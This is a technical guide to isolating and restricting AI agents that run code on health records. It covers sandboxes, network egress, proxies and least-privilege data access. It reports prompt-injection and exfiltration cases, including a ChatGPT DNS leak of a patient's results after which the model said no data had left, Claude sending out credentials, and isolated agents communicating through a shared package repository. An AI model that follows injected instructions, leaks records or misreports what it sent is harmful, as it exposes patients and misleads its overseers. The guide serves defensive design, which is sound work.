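*WebAssembly* is a format for programs that run inside a small, restricted runtime instead of directly on the operating system. With Pyodide, a version of Python for WebAssembly, the service can send the script to run in the user's browser, so a malicious script can't reach the company's server or other users' sessions. To reach the user's own files, an attacker would have to break both the WebAssembly runtime and the browser's sandbox.

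NVIDIA describes running Python in the browser with Pyodide as lighter than using containers or virtual machines. Pyodide can install many Python packages with compiled parts, including pandas, but not those that lack a suitable build. The browser also has to download Python and the packages before it can run the first script, and the available memory limits the size of the tables.

A virtual machine gives the script a separate kernel. A program called a *virtual machine monitor* simulates the hardware, and an attacker who controls everything inside the virtual machine still has to break the monitor to reach the host. A *microVM* simulates only a few devices and runs a minimal Linux kernel, which makes it quick to start and leaves less code to attack. Amazon's Lambda cloud service runs customers' code in Firecracker microVMs.

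A full virtual machine can run a complete, unmodified operating system, so it's compatible with more software than a microVM, such as a statistics package that needs a particular version of Windows. But it starts more slowly and uses more memory. It also isn't necessarily more secure, because its extra simulated devices give an attacker more code to probe.

Virtual machines can also have flaws that let code escape to the host. Andronchik and Lokhmakov list two in Firecracker and one in a similar program, Cloud Hypervisor, all published in 2026. None came with a public demonstration of a complete host takeover. A third program, libkrun, had no published flaws, but it also had no public automated testing programme, so the lack of published flaws may only reflect a lack of thorough searching.

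The developers of these programs generally released fixes on the day they announced a flaw, but products that include the programs can take much longer to adopt them. As of May 2026, the microVM product Arrakis had used the same version of Cloud Hypervisor for 471 days and lacked fixes for two serious flaws. Daytona's standard installation, which uses a weaker type of isolation, had all the recent runc fixes. A builder who chooses a microVM product needs to check which version it includes and who updates it.

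The table puts the options in rough order of strength. The order is least certain among the last four.

| Type of isolation | What an attacker still has to break | Approximate start-up time | Does pandas work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictions inside Python | A filter, by finding one route it misses | None | Yes, but it adds routes around the filter |
| Separate process with limits | Nothing, to read the account's files | 1 ms | Yes |
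| Operating-system sandbox | The rules, or the shared kernel | 6 to 30 ms | Yes |
| Container | The container software, or the shared kernel | 300 ms | Yes |
| gVisor | The Sentry, then the host kernel through a narrow set of calls | 200 ms | Yes |
| WebAssembly in a browser | The runtime, then the browser's sandbox | Depends on the download | Yes, with fewer additional packages |
| MicroVM | The virtual machine monitor | 100 ms | Yes |
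| Full virtual machine | The virtual machine monitor, with more devices to attack | Usually seconds or more | Yes |

The times in milliseconds come from Wang and Zheng, who measured only Sandlock and Docker themselves, so the other times are rough guides. None of the times include loading Python and pandas.

Sandbox start-up time matters much less for health agents than for coding agents, which may run dozens of commands a minute. Even if Google's Personal Health Agent started a new container for every model call, this would add only about two seconds to an average reply, which already takes more than three minutes. Speed is therefore a poor reason to choose weaker isolation for health records.

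### Three arrangements at Anthropic

Anthropic uses a different type of isolation for each of its three main agent products. In the claude.ai chat service, Claude runs code in a gVisor container on Anthropic's servers. The container's files last for one session, and the code has no access to the user's computer. This setup is mainly meant to protect Anthropic's systems and keep users isolated from one another, as a health service with many patients would also need to do.

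Claude Code runs on the user's own computer. At first it asked permission before changing files, running commands or using the network, but users approved about 93% of the requests and paid less attention as the requests piled up. Anthropic then added an operating-system sandbox, using Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap on Linux. Inside it, Claude can read files and write within the project folder, but has no network access by default. Permission requests fell by 84%. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, reports that as of July 2026 users still had to turn this sandbox on themselves.

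Anthropic chose a full virtual machine for Claude Cowork because Cowork's users may not be able to judge whether a command is safe. Passwords stay on the host, outside the virtual machine. Two of the six main protections around the virtual machine operate outside its kernel, so they would hold even if the agent gained full control inside it. Patients are much more like Cowork's users than Claude Code's, so a health app shouldn't ask them to approve Python scripts, and its sandbox should always be on.

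Anthropic reports that, across these products, the established components (gVisor, seccomp and the virtual machine software) held, while parts its own engineers had built around them failed. One failure was the Cowork network filter that let files out to an attacker's account. Another was that Claude Code, when starting up, read a project folder's settings before asking whether the user trusted the folder, and those settings could contain commands that ran immediately. Anthropic received three reports of such weaknesses and fixed them by waiting for the user's answer before reading the settings.

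This is one company's account of its own products, and the escape flaws in runc and Firecracker show that established components also fail. But it does suggest that a small health company should spend its review time on the code it writes itself, where upload handling is a likely weak point. If the orchestrator extracts text from a patient's PDF before the sandbox starts, a malicious file can attack the extraction software outside the sandbox, so extraction should be sandboxed too.

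### Where the orchestrator runs

The orchestrator can run inside the sandbox with the generated script or outside it. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a hosted service that originally ran everything in one container. Generated code ran beside the service's access keys, so an injected instruction only had to get Claude to read them. If the container failed, the session was lost. Engineers couldn't easily investigate failures because opening the container could expose the user's data, which would be a bigger problem with medical records.

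Anthropic moved the orchestrator out of the sandbox, which it now calls like any other tool. The keys stay where generated code can't reach them, and a failed container is easy to replace. Sessions that don't need a container no longer wait for one, which cut the median delay before the first words of a reply by about 60%. *Sandboxing*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes a similar split in the institute's testing tool, where the main process handles the model's tool calls and a separate environment runs the commands and Python code.

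The opposite arrangement, in which the whole agent program runs in a container, can also protect keys. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer built Terok, a tool for coding agents that works this way, at a German research centre and describe it in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026). Software outside the container holds the real keys and adds them to approved requests as they leave. Each task has its own container, without administrator rights on the host. Vyskočil and colleagues state that they trust the host's kernel, and they offer a microVM as an experimental option for stronger isolation.

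An important weakness of an orchestrator outside the sandbox is that it may be able to run commands unsandboxed. Anthropic notes that in Claude Code, a persuasive injected instruction or a tired user's click can cause this. Cowork's original design avoided the problem by putting the agent loop inside the virtual machine, with no outer process that could grant exceptions. Anthropic later moved the loop out because whenever the virtual machine failed, the whole product became unusable, but generated code still runs inside the virtual machine.

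For health records, the orchestrator is usually better placed outside the sandbox, as long as it cannot run scripts on the host, so if the sandbox fails to start, the user should get an error message. The orchestrator should treat the sandbox's output as untrusted. It can accept plain text, simple tables and images up to a fixed size, but not Python pickle files, which can run code when a program opens them.

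### Sessions, temporary files and limits

Reusing a sandbox can leak records even if no code escapes it. A script might save a patient's filtered laboratory table in a temporary folder, and a script for the next patient might read it by mistake. An injected instruction could also make the agent alter a Python library so that it copies or falsifies data in later sessions. Dartmouth's *Securing Agentic Workflows* (2026), a university guide for developers, recommends destroying the environment after each task or rebuilding it on a schedule. Scheduled rebuilds aren't enough if the sandbox handles several patients' records between them.

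A consumer app can use one new environment per session. A clinician's tool should also start a new one each time the clinician switches to another patient. Within a session, scripts for the same patient can share files so that the agent doesn't have to clean the same table again for each question. To avoid delays, a service can keep a few environments ready, provided they have never held patient data. It can also keep saved copies of a running virtual machine, but only if the machine had never held patient data when it was copied, since each copy includes the contents of its memory.

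Deleting temporary files may leave their contents on the disk or in a backup. A safer method is to encrypt the temporary storage with a new random key for each session, keep the key only in the host's memory, and discard it at the end. Any copies left on the disk are then unreadable. For small tables, a folder held entirely in memory is simpler, but the operating system must not move its contents to an unencrypted disk when memory runs short. Crash reports can also contain parts of a table, so they need the same protection. Encryption doesn't restrict the script, which has to read the files.

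Limits on time and memory are necessary even without an attacker, because ordinary mistakes can exhaust a machine. Suppose a user has one heart rate reading and one step count per minute for a year, or 525,600 rows in each table. If a script joins the tables by date instead of by minute, each of the 1,440 heart rate rows in a day matches all 1,440 step rows. The result has about 757 million rows, which take up roughly 18 gigabytes if each row has three eight-byte columns. On a shared server without limits, this could stop other users' sessions.

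A checklist on the website AI Engineer calls for limits on processor use, memory, processes, storage, output and running time, along with tests that exceed them. Builders can't rely on a product's defaults. In the comparison by Andronchik and Lokhmakov, only the gVisor set-up began with any cap on processes, and that cap was 76,946, while an analysis script needs a few dozen at most. The cap should leave room for threads, because Linux control groups count them too and NumPy may start one for each processor core.

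Sandlock's supervisor enforces a memory limit by adding up the memory that a script requests. Wang and Zheng consider this sufficient for buggy code, but they recommend control groups for code that is trying to exhaust the machine, because the kernel then enforces the limit directly. A virtual machine also has a fixed amount of memory.

When a script reaches a limit, the orchestrator should stop it and report a failure to the model, rather than pass on partial output as if it were complete. A script stopped after processing eight months of glucose readings may already have printed an average, which the model could present as the figure for the year.

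### A recommended minimum

On a single user's own device, a reasonable minimum is an operating-system sandbox around a separate process, or Pyodide in a browser. The code should be able to read only the health tables the question needs, with no network access, fixed limits on time and memory, and a temporary folder that the app deletes after each session. An escape would still be serious, because the device also holds messages, photos and passwords, but it would mostly affect one person. An attacker would have to get the agent to follow an injected instruction and then escape the sandbox, and would have to repeat the attack on every device. If the agent often reads documents from strangers, a local microVM is worth the extra work. Prasakis lists several for Mac computers, most of them open source.

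A service that holds many patients' records should use gVisor or a microVM. It should create a new environment for each patient or session and keep the orchestrator outside it. An ordinary container is not enough, because one kernel flaw could expose every session on the same server. An attacker can also open an account and try to exploit such a flaw as often as the service allows. Wang and Zheng recommend microVMs where hostile users share a machine, while Anthropic uses gVisor for this purpose in claude.ai. Andronchik and Lokhmakov's comparison doesn't show which is better for such a service, because it excluded services where customers share machines. It also excluded side-channel attacks through a shared processor, so a service with especially sensitive records may want separate servers for different hospitals.

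Services can also combine layers. In *Sandboxing and AI*, the security engineer Ashley Kingscote (2026) prefers gVisor inside several other controls, with monitoring throughout. A service can further limit exposure by keeping the patient database and its passwords off the servers that run scripts. The orchestrator can copy in only the rows for the current session, so that an attacker who escapes the sandbox finds only the records of the patients using that server at the time.

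## Restricting network access

Isolation keeps a script away from the rest of the computer, but the script can still send records over any network connection the sandbox allows. *Egress* is any traffic that leaves the sandbox, including uploads as well as name lookups and package downloads, which builders can easily overlook. The safest default for code that handles health records is to block all egress.

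### Why most analyses can run offline

A health analysis usually needs the user's data, some Python libraries and perhaps a reference table. The orchestrator can copy the data into a folder that the sandbox can read, and the builder can install the libraries in advance.

The files are generally small. Each synthetic user that Merrill and colleagues created for PHIA had up to 31 days of data, so the daily table had at most 31 rows. Even a year of heart rate readings, one per minute, takes up about 13 megabytes if each row has three eight-byte columns. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers a hosted sandbox for agents, AgentCore Code Interpreter. According to AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter*, a developer can send up to 100 megabytes with the request, so the script does not have to download the data. The security company BeyondTrust (2026) reports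 that the service comes with more than 270 third-party libraries, including pandas and NumPy.

Reference data can go into the sandbox in the same way. A script that compares a cholesterol result with national averages can read the averages from a file that the builder updates every few months. If a script needs a library that isn't installed, the orchestrator can return a list of those that are, and the builder can consider adding the missing library to the next version.

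Working offline also limits the damage a compromised package can do. BeyondTrust points out that such a package could contact an attacker as soon as a script imports it. Without a network connection, it can't send anything out, but it could still falsify results.

The simplest way to enforce the default is to give the sandbox no network connection, which avoids the risk of misconfigured firewall rules. A builder can start a virtual machine without a network card, or a container whose only network interface carries traffic within the container. The orchestrator then passes files in and collects results through a shared folder or a local channel.

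The sandbox doesn't need a connection to the language model either if the orchestrator runs outside the sandbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026), a design for agents on the container management system Kubernetes, starts by blocking all incoming and outgoing traffic for the agent and its sandboxes. It then lets the agent contact the model and a gateway to its tools, while the sandboxes typically get no outside access. If a task needs the internet, the request goes through a proxy that inspects it, and someone has to approve it.

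### Rules that don't depend on the model

Network rules have to work even if the model is trying to send the data. In a February 2026 exercise at Anthropic, Claude sent out a colleague's credentials in 24 of 25 runs because the user asked it to. Anthropic says a human contractor with the same instructions would have done the same. A rule that blocks unknown destinations applies whether or not the request is legitimate.

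*Silent Egress* (2026) tested both kinds of defence against hidden instructions meant to make an agent leak data. Combining two prompt-level defences still let 56.7% of the attacks succeed, while a domain allowlist stopped all of them. The comparison somewhat favours the allowlist because the attacker's domain was clearly outside it, and the paper warns that attackers who adapt may find other channels. Several such channels have been found in real products.

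### Name lookups

Computers contact each other by numerical address, so a program connecting to a website first uses the *Domain Name System* (DNS) to look up the address for the site's name. The lookup can pass through several servers and end at one that the domain's owner controls. The name being looked up can therefore carry information to that owner, even if a firewall blocks the connection that would normally follow.

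Check Point Research's *ChatGPT Data Leakage via a Hidden Outbound Channel* (30 March 2026) describes this weakness in the environment where ChatGPT ran Python code. The environment blocked ordinary internet connections but still answered name lookups. The researchers built a customised version of ChatGPT to act as a personal doctor. A user described some symptoms, uploaded a PDF of laboratory results that included the patient's name, and asked for an interpretation. The reply looked normal, but the researchers' server received the patient's identity and the medical assessment.

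When the user asked whether the data had gone anywhere, ChatGPT answered that it had not. According to Check Point Research, the model treated the environment as unable to send data out, so it did not treat the leak as a transfer that needed the user's approval. OpenAI told the researchers it had already found the underlying problem itself, and it finished deploying a fix on 20 February 2026.

BeyondTrust found a similar gap in AgentCore Code Interpreter's "Sandbox" network mode, which AWS originally advertised as "complete isolation with no external access". BeyondTrust reported on 1 September 2025 that the mode still answered public name lookups. AWS deployed a fix on 1 November, withdrew it within weeks, and said in December that it would change the documentation instead. By then Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had reported the same gap. AWS closed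 it on 15 April 2026, a month after BeyondTrust published its findings.

AWS told BeyondTrust that the service was working as expected and that Sandbox mode needed name lookups to reach Amazon's storage service, S3. The mode now resolves only S3 names, and AWS's *Resource management* describes it as having "limited external network access". A customer who chose the mode in 2025 because of its original description had to notice the new wording to learn that the isolation was incomplete. The developer Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxing products rarely document them thoroughly, which makes it hard to know how far to trust the products.

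For complete isolation, AWS recommends "VPC mode", which connects the interpreter to a private network that the customer controls. An automatic AWS compliance rule, *bedrockagentcore-codeinterpreter-networkmode-check*, marks interpreters in either of the other two modes as non-compliant. But Gębala reports in *AWS Bedrock AgentCore* that on 26 April 2026 VPC mode still leaked name lookups unless the customer had also set up AWS's DNS firewall.

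A sandbox with no network doesn't need name lookups, so the builder can remove the service that answers them. If a few outside addresses are necessary, the proxy described below can do the lookups. A DNS filter alone isn't enough, because a script can connect directly to a numerical address. AWS's *Network architecture*, a sample design for customers, acknowledges this gap. A firewall based only on numerical addresses isn't enough either, because outside services change their addresses, as *Containing the Autonomous Operator* explains. So the builder needs to control both names and connections.

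### Other routes that stay open

**Package mirrors and shared caches.** Many organisations let sandboxes install libraries from an internal mirror, a server that keeps copies of public packages. Although the mirror is inside the network, it often has its own internet access, and several sandboxes may share it. If a script can leave files or other traces there, a script working for another patient may be able to read them. In July 2026, about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents communicated with one another through a shared package repository, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

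OpenAI responded by first denying all outbound network access to the workloads in that research environment and later removing the package service from it. Jason Keirstead, chief technology officer of LangGuard AI, told The Stack that the agents had never needed a caching proxy. He suggested having them ask a person or another agent to put the packages in a read-only location. For a health agent, this could be a folder of reviewed libraries that every sandbox can read but not change.

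**Cloud metadata addresses.** A virtual machine in the cloud can usually request information about itself from an internal address, including temporary credentials for other cloud services. These requests never cross the internet, so rules that restrict internet access don't block them. Unit 42 found that the metadata service in AWS's AgentCore returned such credentials in response to a simple request. On 14 February 2026, AWS began requiring a session token for these requests from newly deployed agents in AgentCore's runtime, the part that runs the agent itself.

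The token helps against an attacker who can only trick a web application into fetching an address, but it does little against a generated script, which can request a token as easily as any other program on the machine. The builder should block the metadata address from the sandbox or, if the service needs that address, give the machine's account almost no permissions.

**Internal hospital services.** A sandbox on a hospital's network may have no internet access but still be able to reach the laboratory system, the image archive or the mail server. Some of these systems can send data outside the network. A mail server, for example, may accept a message from any computer on the network and deliver it to any address. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) recommends blocking private address ranges, internal names, metadata addresses and administrative services unless there is a clear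 need for them. It also recommends that administrative services require a login instead of trusting any computer on the same network.

A script with no network access can still write a file that contacts an outside server when someone opens it outside the sandbox. If a chat window automatically loads an image from a web address that the model wrote, the user's browser sends a request to that address, including any health data the address contains. The same can happen when a report loads an outside image or the user clicks a link.

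Park's *Unveiling AI Agent Vulnerabilities Part II*, from the security company Trend Micro, describes how a program left running in ChatGPT's sandbox could replace the links in a user's Word or Excel files. The user might then send the altered file to colleagues. Park recommends restricting background programs and checking data that enters or leaves the sandbox. A health app can also convert charts to plain image files, refuse to load pictures from outside addresses, and remove links that a script has added to a report.

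### How a filtering proxy works

Some products can't avoid giving the sandbox a little network access. A hospital's agent might need the latest list of medicine codes from a government website, for example. A *filtering proxy* is a program that receives each request from the sandbox, decides whether to allow it, and contacts the website on the sandbox's behalf. It would handle the request for medicine codes as follows:

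1. A firewall forces the script to use the proxy by rejecting every other connection. In *Permission Denied* (2026), a test of coding agents in restricted environments, this rule also covers any further programs that the agent starts.
2. The script asks the proxy for the file. Web traffic normally travels through an encrypted tunnel, so the proxy has to decrypt the request to read it. For this to work, the sandbox must trust a certificate that the builder has issued.
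3. The proxy compares the request with an ordered list of rules. A rule can specify the website, the path to a particular file, and the method, such as GET to fetch something or POST to send something.
4. If no rule permits the request, the proxy refuses it and records the refusal.
5. If a rule does permit it, the proxy looks up the website's address, checks that the address isn't an internal one, fetches the file and passes it to the script.

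*Avalon-M1* (2026), a paper on training AI agents, describes a working proxy that checks requests inside the encrypted tunnel. Without this step, a proxy could see which website a script was contacting but not what the script was doing there. But because the proxy can read everything that passes through it, its logs may contain health data and need the same protection as the records.

The address in a GET request can contain text, so blocking POST requests doesn't make a website safe to contact. The rule for the medicine codes should allow one exact path and reject any additions to it. Better still, the orchestrator could download the codes once a day and copy them into each new sandbox, so the script wouldn't need the proxy.

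The *Avalon-M1* proxy has a mode that logs what it would block but lets everything through. This helps show what access an agent needs, but a health service should use it only with made-up records. The proxy can also change its rules during a session. For example, a sandbox can install packages under looser rules, then switch to stricter ones before the agent runs its first command. The switch command finishes only once the new rules are in force, so a health service should wait for it to finish before copying any records into the sandbox.

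The proxy in *Permission Denied* allows access to 205 domains, a list based on the default for the web version of Claude Code. A list that long may suit programmers, who use many public services. It would be far too long for scripts that read medical records, because the builder would have to consider everything a script could do on each domain.

### What an allowed address permits

The Claude Cowork incident shows why the length of the allowlist matters. The network filter checked only each request's destination, so Claude could send a user's files to another customer's Anthropic account without breaking any network rule.

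Anthropic fixed this with a proxy inside the virtual machine that accepts only requests carrying the session's own token. It rejects requests with anyone else's key, even though the destination is the same. The proxy also blocks one way of asking Anthropic's servers to fetch material from elsewhere. Anthropic couldn't run the token check on its own servers because requests from Cowork look the same there as requests from any other program, and only the virtual machine can tell which token belongs to the session.

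Anthropic now describes each entry on an allowlist as a "capability grant". A script that can contact a domain can use every function available there, including ones the builder has never heard of. Anthropic had built the failed filter itself, so a small health company would probably do better to configure an established proxy than to write its own.

After AWS had closed the gap in name lookups, Sonrai Security's *Global S3* showed that a script in Sandbox mode could still read from and write to other organisations' S3 storage. Sonrai doesn't classify this as a flaw, because AWS designed the mode to give access to S3 and can't know which storage areas each customer needs. Sonrai recommends VPC mode with a policy that names the permitted storage areas, so that requests for any others fail.

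A service that only supplies files can still give agents more than the builder intended. The agents in *Avalon-M1* had to solve programming tasks based on public code, and the sandbox let them download packages from a public server for the Go programming language. That server also offered later versions of the same code, which could contain the solution. The access rules had to block the task's own code, and all copies of it under other names, before allowing the rest of the server.

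For each address on the allowlist, a builder should ask who else has an account there, whether a script could send data to those accounts, and whether the proxy can tell the accounts apart. If the proxy can't, the orchestrator should make the request instead, using an account and a destination that the script can't change.

### Combining records with web search

An agent like PHIA needs both the user's records and the web. PHIA's search tool, which takes information from the top results on reputable domains, is separate from its sandbox. A builder can preserve this separation by blocking the sandbox's outbound network access and having the orchestrator run the searches. The search company then sees the operator's network address instead of the user's. But the model still writes the queries and may have read the output of scripts that used the records, so its queries could reveal health data.

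Suppose a woman asks the agent why she is always tired and where she could see a specialist. Her records include a rare disease diagnosis and her address in a town of 8,000 people. An offline script calculates her average sleep. The model then writes a search query with her name, age, disease and town, and the orchestrator removes her name and age.

The remaining query could still identify her. If the disease affects one person in 100,000, the expected number of other patients in the town is about 0.08, and she has a 92% chance of being the only one. In a town of 20,000 people, the chance would still be about 82%. *A method for managing re-identification risk from small geographic areas in Canada* notes that the HIPAA Privacy Rule treats areas with fewer than 20,000 people as small, and that people in small areas tend to be easier to identify.

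The search company may not know the patient's name, but other sources could reveal it. In *Participation in patient support forums*, Gow, Moffatt and Blackport (2020) looked at what 80 patients with eight rare diseases had revealed about themselves online. They argue that such forums make patients' personal details readily available alongside their disease, which could help someone identify a patient in supposedly anonymous data.

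The table compares four queries that the orchestrator could send for this user.

| Search query | What the search company could infer |
|---|---|
| The disease, "specialist" and the town | Someone in the town probably has the disease, and probably only one person fits |
| The disease and "specialist" | One of the agent's users has the disease or is interested in it |
| "National list of rare disease clinics" | One of the agent's users is interested in rare diseases |
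| "Common causes of tiredness in adults" | Almost nothing |

The national list is enough to answer her question about a specialist. The orchestrator can download the whole list and copy it into the sandbox, where a script selects the nearest clinic that treats her disease, so neither the disease nor the town leaves the system. A local copy of medical literature, like the one at Saint-Luc, makes many other searches unnecessary.

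Controlling what a series of queries reveals is harder. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents questions that required both private company documents and web searches. A second model saw only the search queries and tried to work out facts from the documents. When the agent was Qwen3-4B, a small model, the second model succeeded at least partly in 34.0% of runs. Telling the agent to protect private information reduced this to 25.5%, mainly because the agent searched less often. Training the agent only to answer more questions correctly raised the rate to 51.8%.

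Training that also penalised leaks reduced the figure to 6.5%, and the agent still answered more questions correctly than the original model. Also removing every named person, place and organisation from its queries reduced leaks to 1.1%, but the share of tasks it completed fell from 58.1% to 52.6%. These figures depend partly on which model is used to infer the facts. In a smaller comparison, a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.7, found leaks in 14.3% of the trained agent's runs, compared with 7.3% for the usual judge. The documents were about companies, so the rates may differ for health data.

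Clinical facts sent to a remote model can help identify a patient. In *PrivMeSA*, a study with hospital records, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a local model consult more capable remote models about emergency patients. In one example, the clinical facts in its messages narrowed a register of 205,504 patients down to 9. They also tested an earlier method that rewrites each request before sending it. With one of the two local models, an attacker who combined each patient's visits could still narrow the possible matches to ten or fewer for at least 91% of patients.

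Wang and colleagues then trained the local model with a penalty based on everything it sent during a visit. After this training, none of the patients in the test could be narrowed down that far. The measure assumes an attacker who can search the full register, which few search companies could do. But the test shows that a filter should consider all the queries sent so far, including those from earlier sessions, instead of checking each one separately.

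Automatic rewriting also makes queries less useful. *Need to Know* (2026) tested a method that keeps only the details the recipient needs. A language model rated 11.2% of the rewritten queries as both useful and low-risk. Presidio, a tool that removes personal details, scored 14.8%, but 9.0% of its queries were neither useful nor safe, compared with 3.6% for the new method.

A health agent can avoid much of this by not letting the model write free-form queries after it has seen the records. Instead, the model can choose from a list of general topics, and the orchestrator turns its choice into a query. Alternatively, a separate model that never receives the records can write the query from a short description of the topic. The orchestrator still has to check that description, because users often include personal details in their questions.

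The same restriction should apply to opening web pages. A page might contain hidden instructions for the model to visit an address that includes the user's test results, and visiting it would send the results to whoever runs that site. The orchestrator should therefore open an address only if the search engine returned that exact address and the site is approved.

Some searches won't work without the name of the disease. For these, the app can show the user the exact query and ask whether to send it. A patient can judge a search query of a few words much more easily than a Python script. But the app should ask rarely, because users become less attentive when they get many requests, as happened with Claude Code.

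## Limiting what the code can read, change and call

A script with no network connection can still misuse the data it can access. It can print a diagnosis that the question didn't call for, which sends that diagnosis to the model's host. It can also read the wrong patient's rows or overwrite a table that a later script relies on. The usual remedy is *least privilege*, a computer security rule that gives a program only the access its task requires.

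### The records one question needs

For health records, least privilege means deciding which patients, tables, columns and dates each question needs. Heydari and colleagues' data science agent has three tables for each user: a daily summary, a list of activities, and population percentiles by gender and age group. The question "How did my steps affect my resting heart rate last month?", which is nearly identical to one of their examples, needs one of those tables, a few of its columns and about a month of rows.

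The orchestrator can prepare an *extract*, a file that contains only those rows and columns, before the sandbox starts. It then mounts the file read-only, so the operating system lets the script read the file but not change it. The script writes charts and intermediate tables to a separate temporary folder. Read-only access also helps accuracy. If a script deleted the days with blank entries from the extract, every later script in the session would work from altered data.

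The model can propose what the extract should contain, since the Personal Health Agent's analysis plan already specifies a period and columns. But a model that has read a malicious document might request all the user's data, so it is safer for the model to make its request before it reads any free text from the records or the web. The orchestrator can then check the request against fixed rules, such as one that blocks access to the laboratory table for questions about exercise. If a request goes beyond the rules, the app can ask the user in plain words: "This answer would also use your list of medicines. Is that all right?"

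An extract can also be too narrow. A count of 900 steps may mean the watch spent the day on its charger, so if the table records how long the user wore the watch, the extract should include that column. Without it, the script may mistake the day for a rest day without raising an error. The extract should contain the columns a competent analyst would ask for, even if the script could run with fewer.

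### Credentials outside the sandbox

A script should never hold a database password or access key, because these usually give access to far more data than one extract. It doesn't need them if the orchestrator, or a data service behind it, logs in, runs the query and passes the script the extract as a file.

Some products need live calls during a session, for example to fetch a new glucose reading. *Controlled Autonomy for Agentic AI* (Ali, Mavroeidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway that adds the credentials to approved calls, much as Terok does for coding agents. Before approving a call, the gateway checks who is requesting it and whose data it would access.

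In tests on ten sets of synthetic requests, the gateway's policy raised the share of attacks prevented by 6.2 percentage points compared with ordinary permissions based on job role. Most of the gain came from the rule that the requester and the data must belong to the same organisation. Compared with a system that already had this rule, the full policy added 2.3 points and wrongly refused about 4% of legitimate requests. The attacks were artificial, so the percentages may not carry over to a real service, but they suggest that a small team should make sure it matches requesters to records correctly before it writes a more elaborate policy.

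### Free-form code or fixed tools

In one design, the model can write any Python code, and the extract and the sandbox limit what that code can do. This suits questions nobody foresaw. If a user asks whether long walks lower her heart rate the next day, but only in weeks when she sleeps badly, the model can write a script that lines up the dates and separates the weeks. The script can use only the data in the extract, but it can print every row of it. Bans on particular Python functions and human approval of scripts may catch some mistakes, and the extract limits the damage from any they miss.

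In the other design, the model can only call tools that engineers have written and reviewed; it can't write code. One tool might return the average of a chosen measurement for a chosen month. Each tool checks its inputs, runs a fixed query and returns a short result. Engineers can test every tool in advance, but as with PlanTwin's list of permitted operations, the agent can't answer a question that no tool covers.

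*An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* (Bellucci, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that falls between the two. MedCP, at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), lets researchers ask questions about the de-identified records of more than six million patients. Two of its four tools show what its databases contain, and the other two run queries. One database holds the health records, and the other is a *knowledge graph*, a network of facts about diseases, genes and drugs. The tools are fixed, but the model writes the queries, using SQL for the health records. When a query isn't enough, the model also writes Python and runs it on the results.

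MedCP enforces read-only access at three points. The prompt includes an instruction to write only queries that read data. A connector then checks that each SQL query starts with a permitted word, such as SELECT, and contains no command such as INSERT or DELETE. Finally, the database account has only read permission. This permission is the most dependable safeguard because nobody has to list every dangerous command. For example, in Microsoft's SQL Server, which UCSF uses, one form of SELECT creates a new table, and a word filter could easily miss it.

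The queries run inside the health network, and only de-identified or aggregate results go to the model, through a gateway covered by a business associate contract. The database credentials are stored on the researcher's machine and never passed to the model, but a builder who copies the design should still check that the generated Python can't open the credentials file.

Least privilege also means limiting which data a read-only account can read. MedCP's account has a standard SQL Server role that normally allows it to read every table in the database. That may be acceptable for approved researchers working with de-identified records, but in an app for patients it would let one faulty query read everyone's data.

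Bellucci and colleagues tested MedCP on 100 research questions in ten tiers of difficulty. A physician and a bioinformatician scored each answer from 0 (incorrect or misleading) to 2 (fully correct). GPT-5.5 averaged 1.27 with the knowledge graph and 1.05 without it, while Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 1.02 with it and 0.84 without. With the graph, both models averaged above 1.5 on the easier half of the questions, but on the harder half GPT-5.5 averaged 1.00 and Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 0.49.

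Most of the queries were valid SQL, so the low scores came largely from silent errors, such as wrong time windows and wrong denominators. One answer about a trend in potassium results scored 0 because of truncated data, a badly chosen patient group and a problem with units. MedCP keeps every query and script, so an expert can rerun the analysis and find the mistake.

The table shows how the designs would handle four questions.

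| Question | Free-form Python on one patient's extract | Fixed tools only | Read-only queries written by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was my average resting heart rate last month? | Yes | Yes, with a tool for averages | Yes |
| Do long walks lower my heart rate the next day when I sleep badly? | Yes, if the extract includes sleep | Only if someone has built a tool for it | Yes, probably with some Python afterwards |
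| How has my cholesterol changed over ten years? | Only if the extract goes back that far | Yes, with a tool for laboratory results | Yes |
| How many patients started a statin last year? | No | Yes, with a tool for counts | Yes |

A consumer app can combine the designs by using fixed tools for common questions and running free-form Python on a data extract for the rest. Neither method gives the model direct access to the database.

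### Keeping patients' sessions separate

A service with many patients has to decide whose records each request may access. Many systems let the caller supply a customer or patient number, then check that the logged-in user may see that record. This works in ordinary software because a programmer has decided which number the program sends. In an agent, the model chooses the number, and text it has read can influence the choice.

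Suppose a doctor is allowed to view 800 patients' records and asks the agent to summarise a letter about one of them. The agent follows a hidden instruction in the letter to fetch another patient's results. The server checks the doctor's permission, correctly finds it valid and returns the results.

Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, analyse this problem. Their title adapts an older term, the *confused deputy*, for a program that someone tricks into using its authority on their behalf. They write the data at risk as

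Reachable(*p*) = ⋃ Rows(*t*), for every *t* in *E*(*p*)

Here *p* is the user, *E*(*p*) is the set of customers whose data the user may see, and Rows(*t*) is the data of customer *t*. If each patient counts as a customer, one successful injection against the doctor's agent exposes the data of all 800 patients, even though the conversation is about only one of them.

Baig and colleagues tested three tool designs in 373 trials with eight model configurations, using data from a hotel management system. Each agent worked for a user who was allowed to see data for three hotels and was currently working on one. In some trials, the user gave a plausible reason for wanting another hotel's figures, such as a comparison between properties. The table shows the results of those trials.

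| Tool design | Trials | Trials that returned another hotel's data |
|---|---|---|
| The model supplies a hotel number, and the server checks the user's permission | 41 | 26 |
| The tool accepts no hotel number, and the session determines the hotel | 56 | 12, none through the tool |
| The model supplies a hotel number, and the prompt forbids fetching other hotels | 33 | 0 |

The user was allowed to see the data for all three hotels, so these results show agents fetching data outside the task but within the user's permissions. The server in the first row never refused a request, so agents got another hotel's data in all 26 trials where they tried. In the other 15 trials, the agents ran on newer models, three versions of GPT-5.6, and didn't try.

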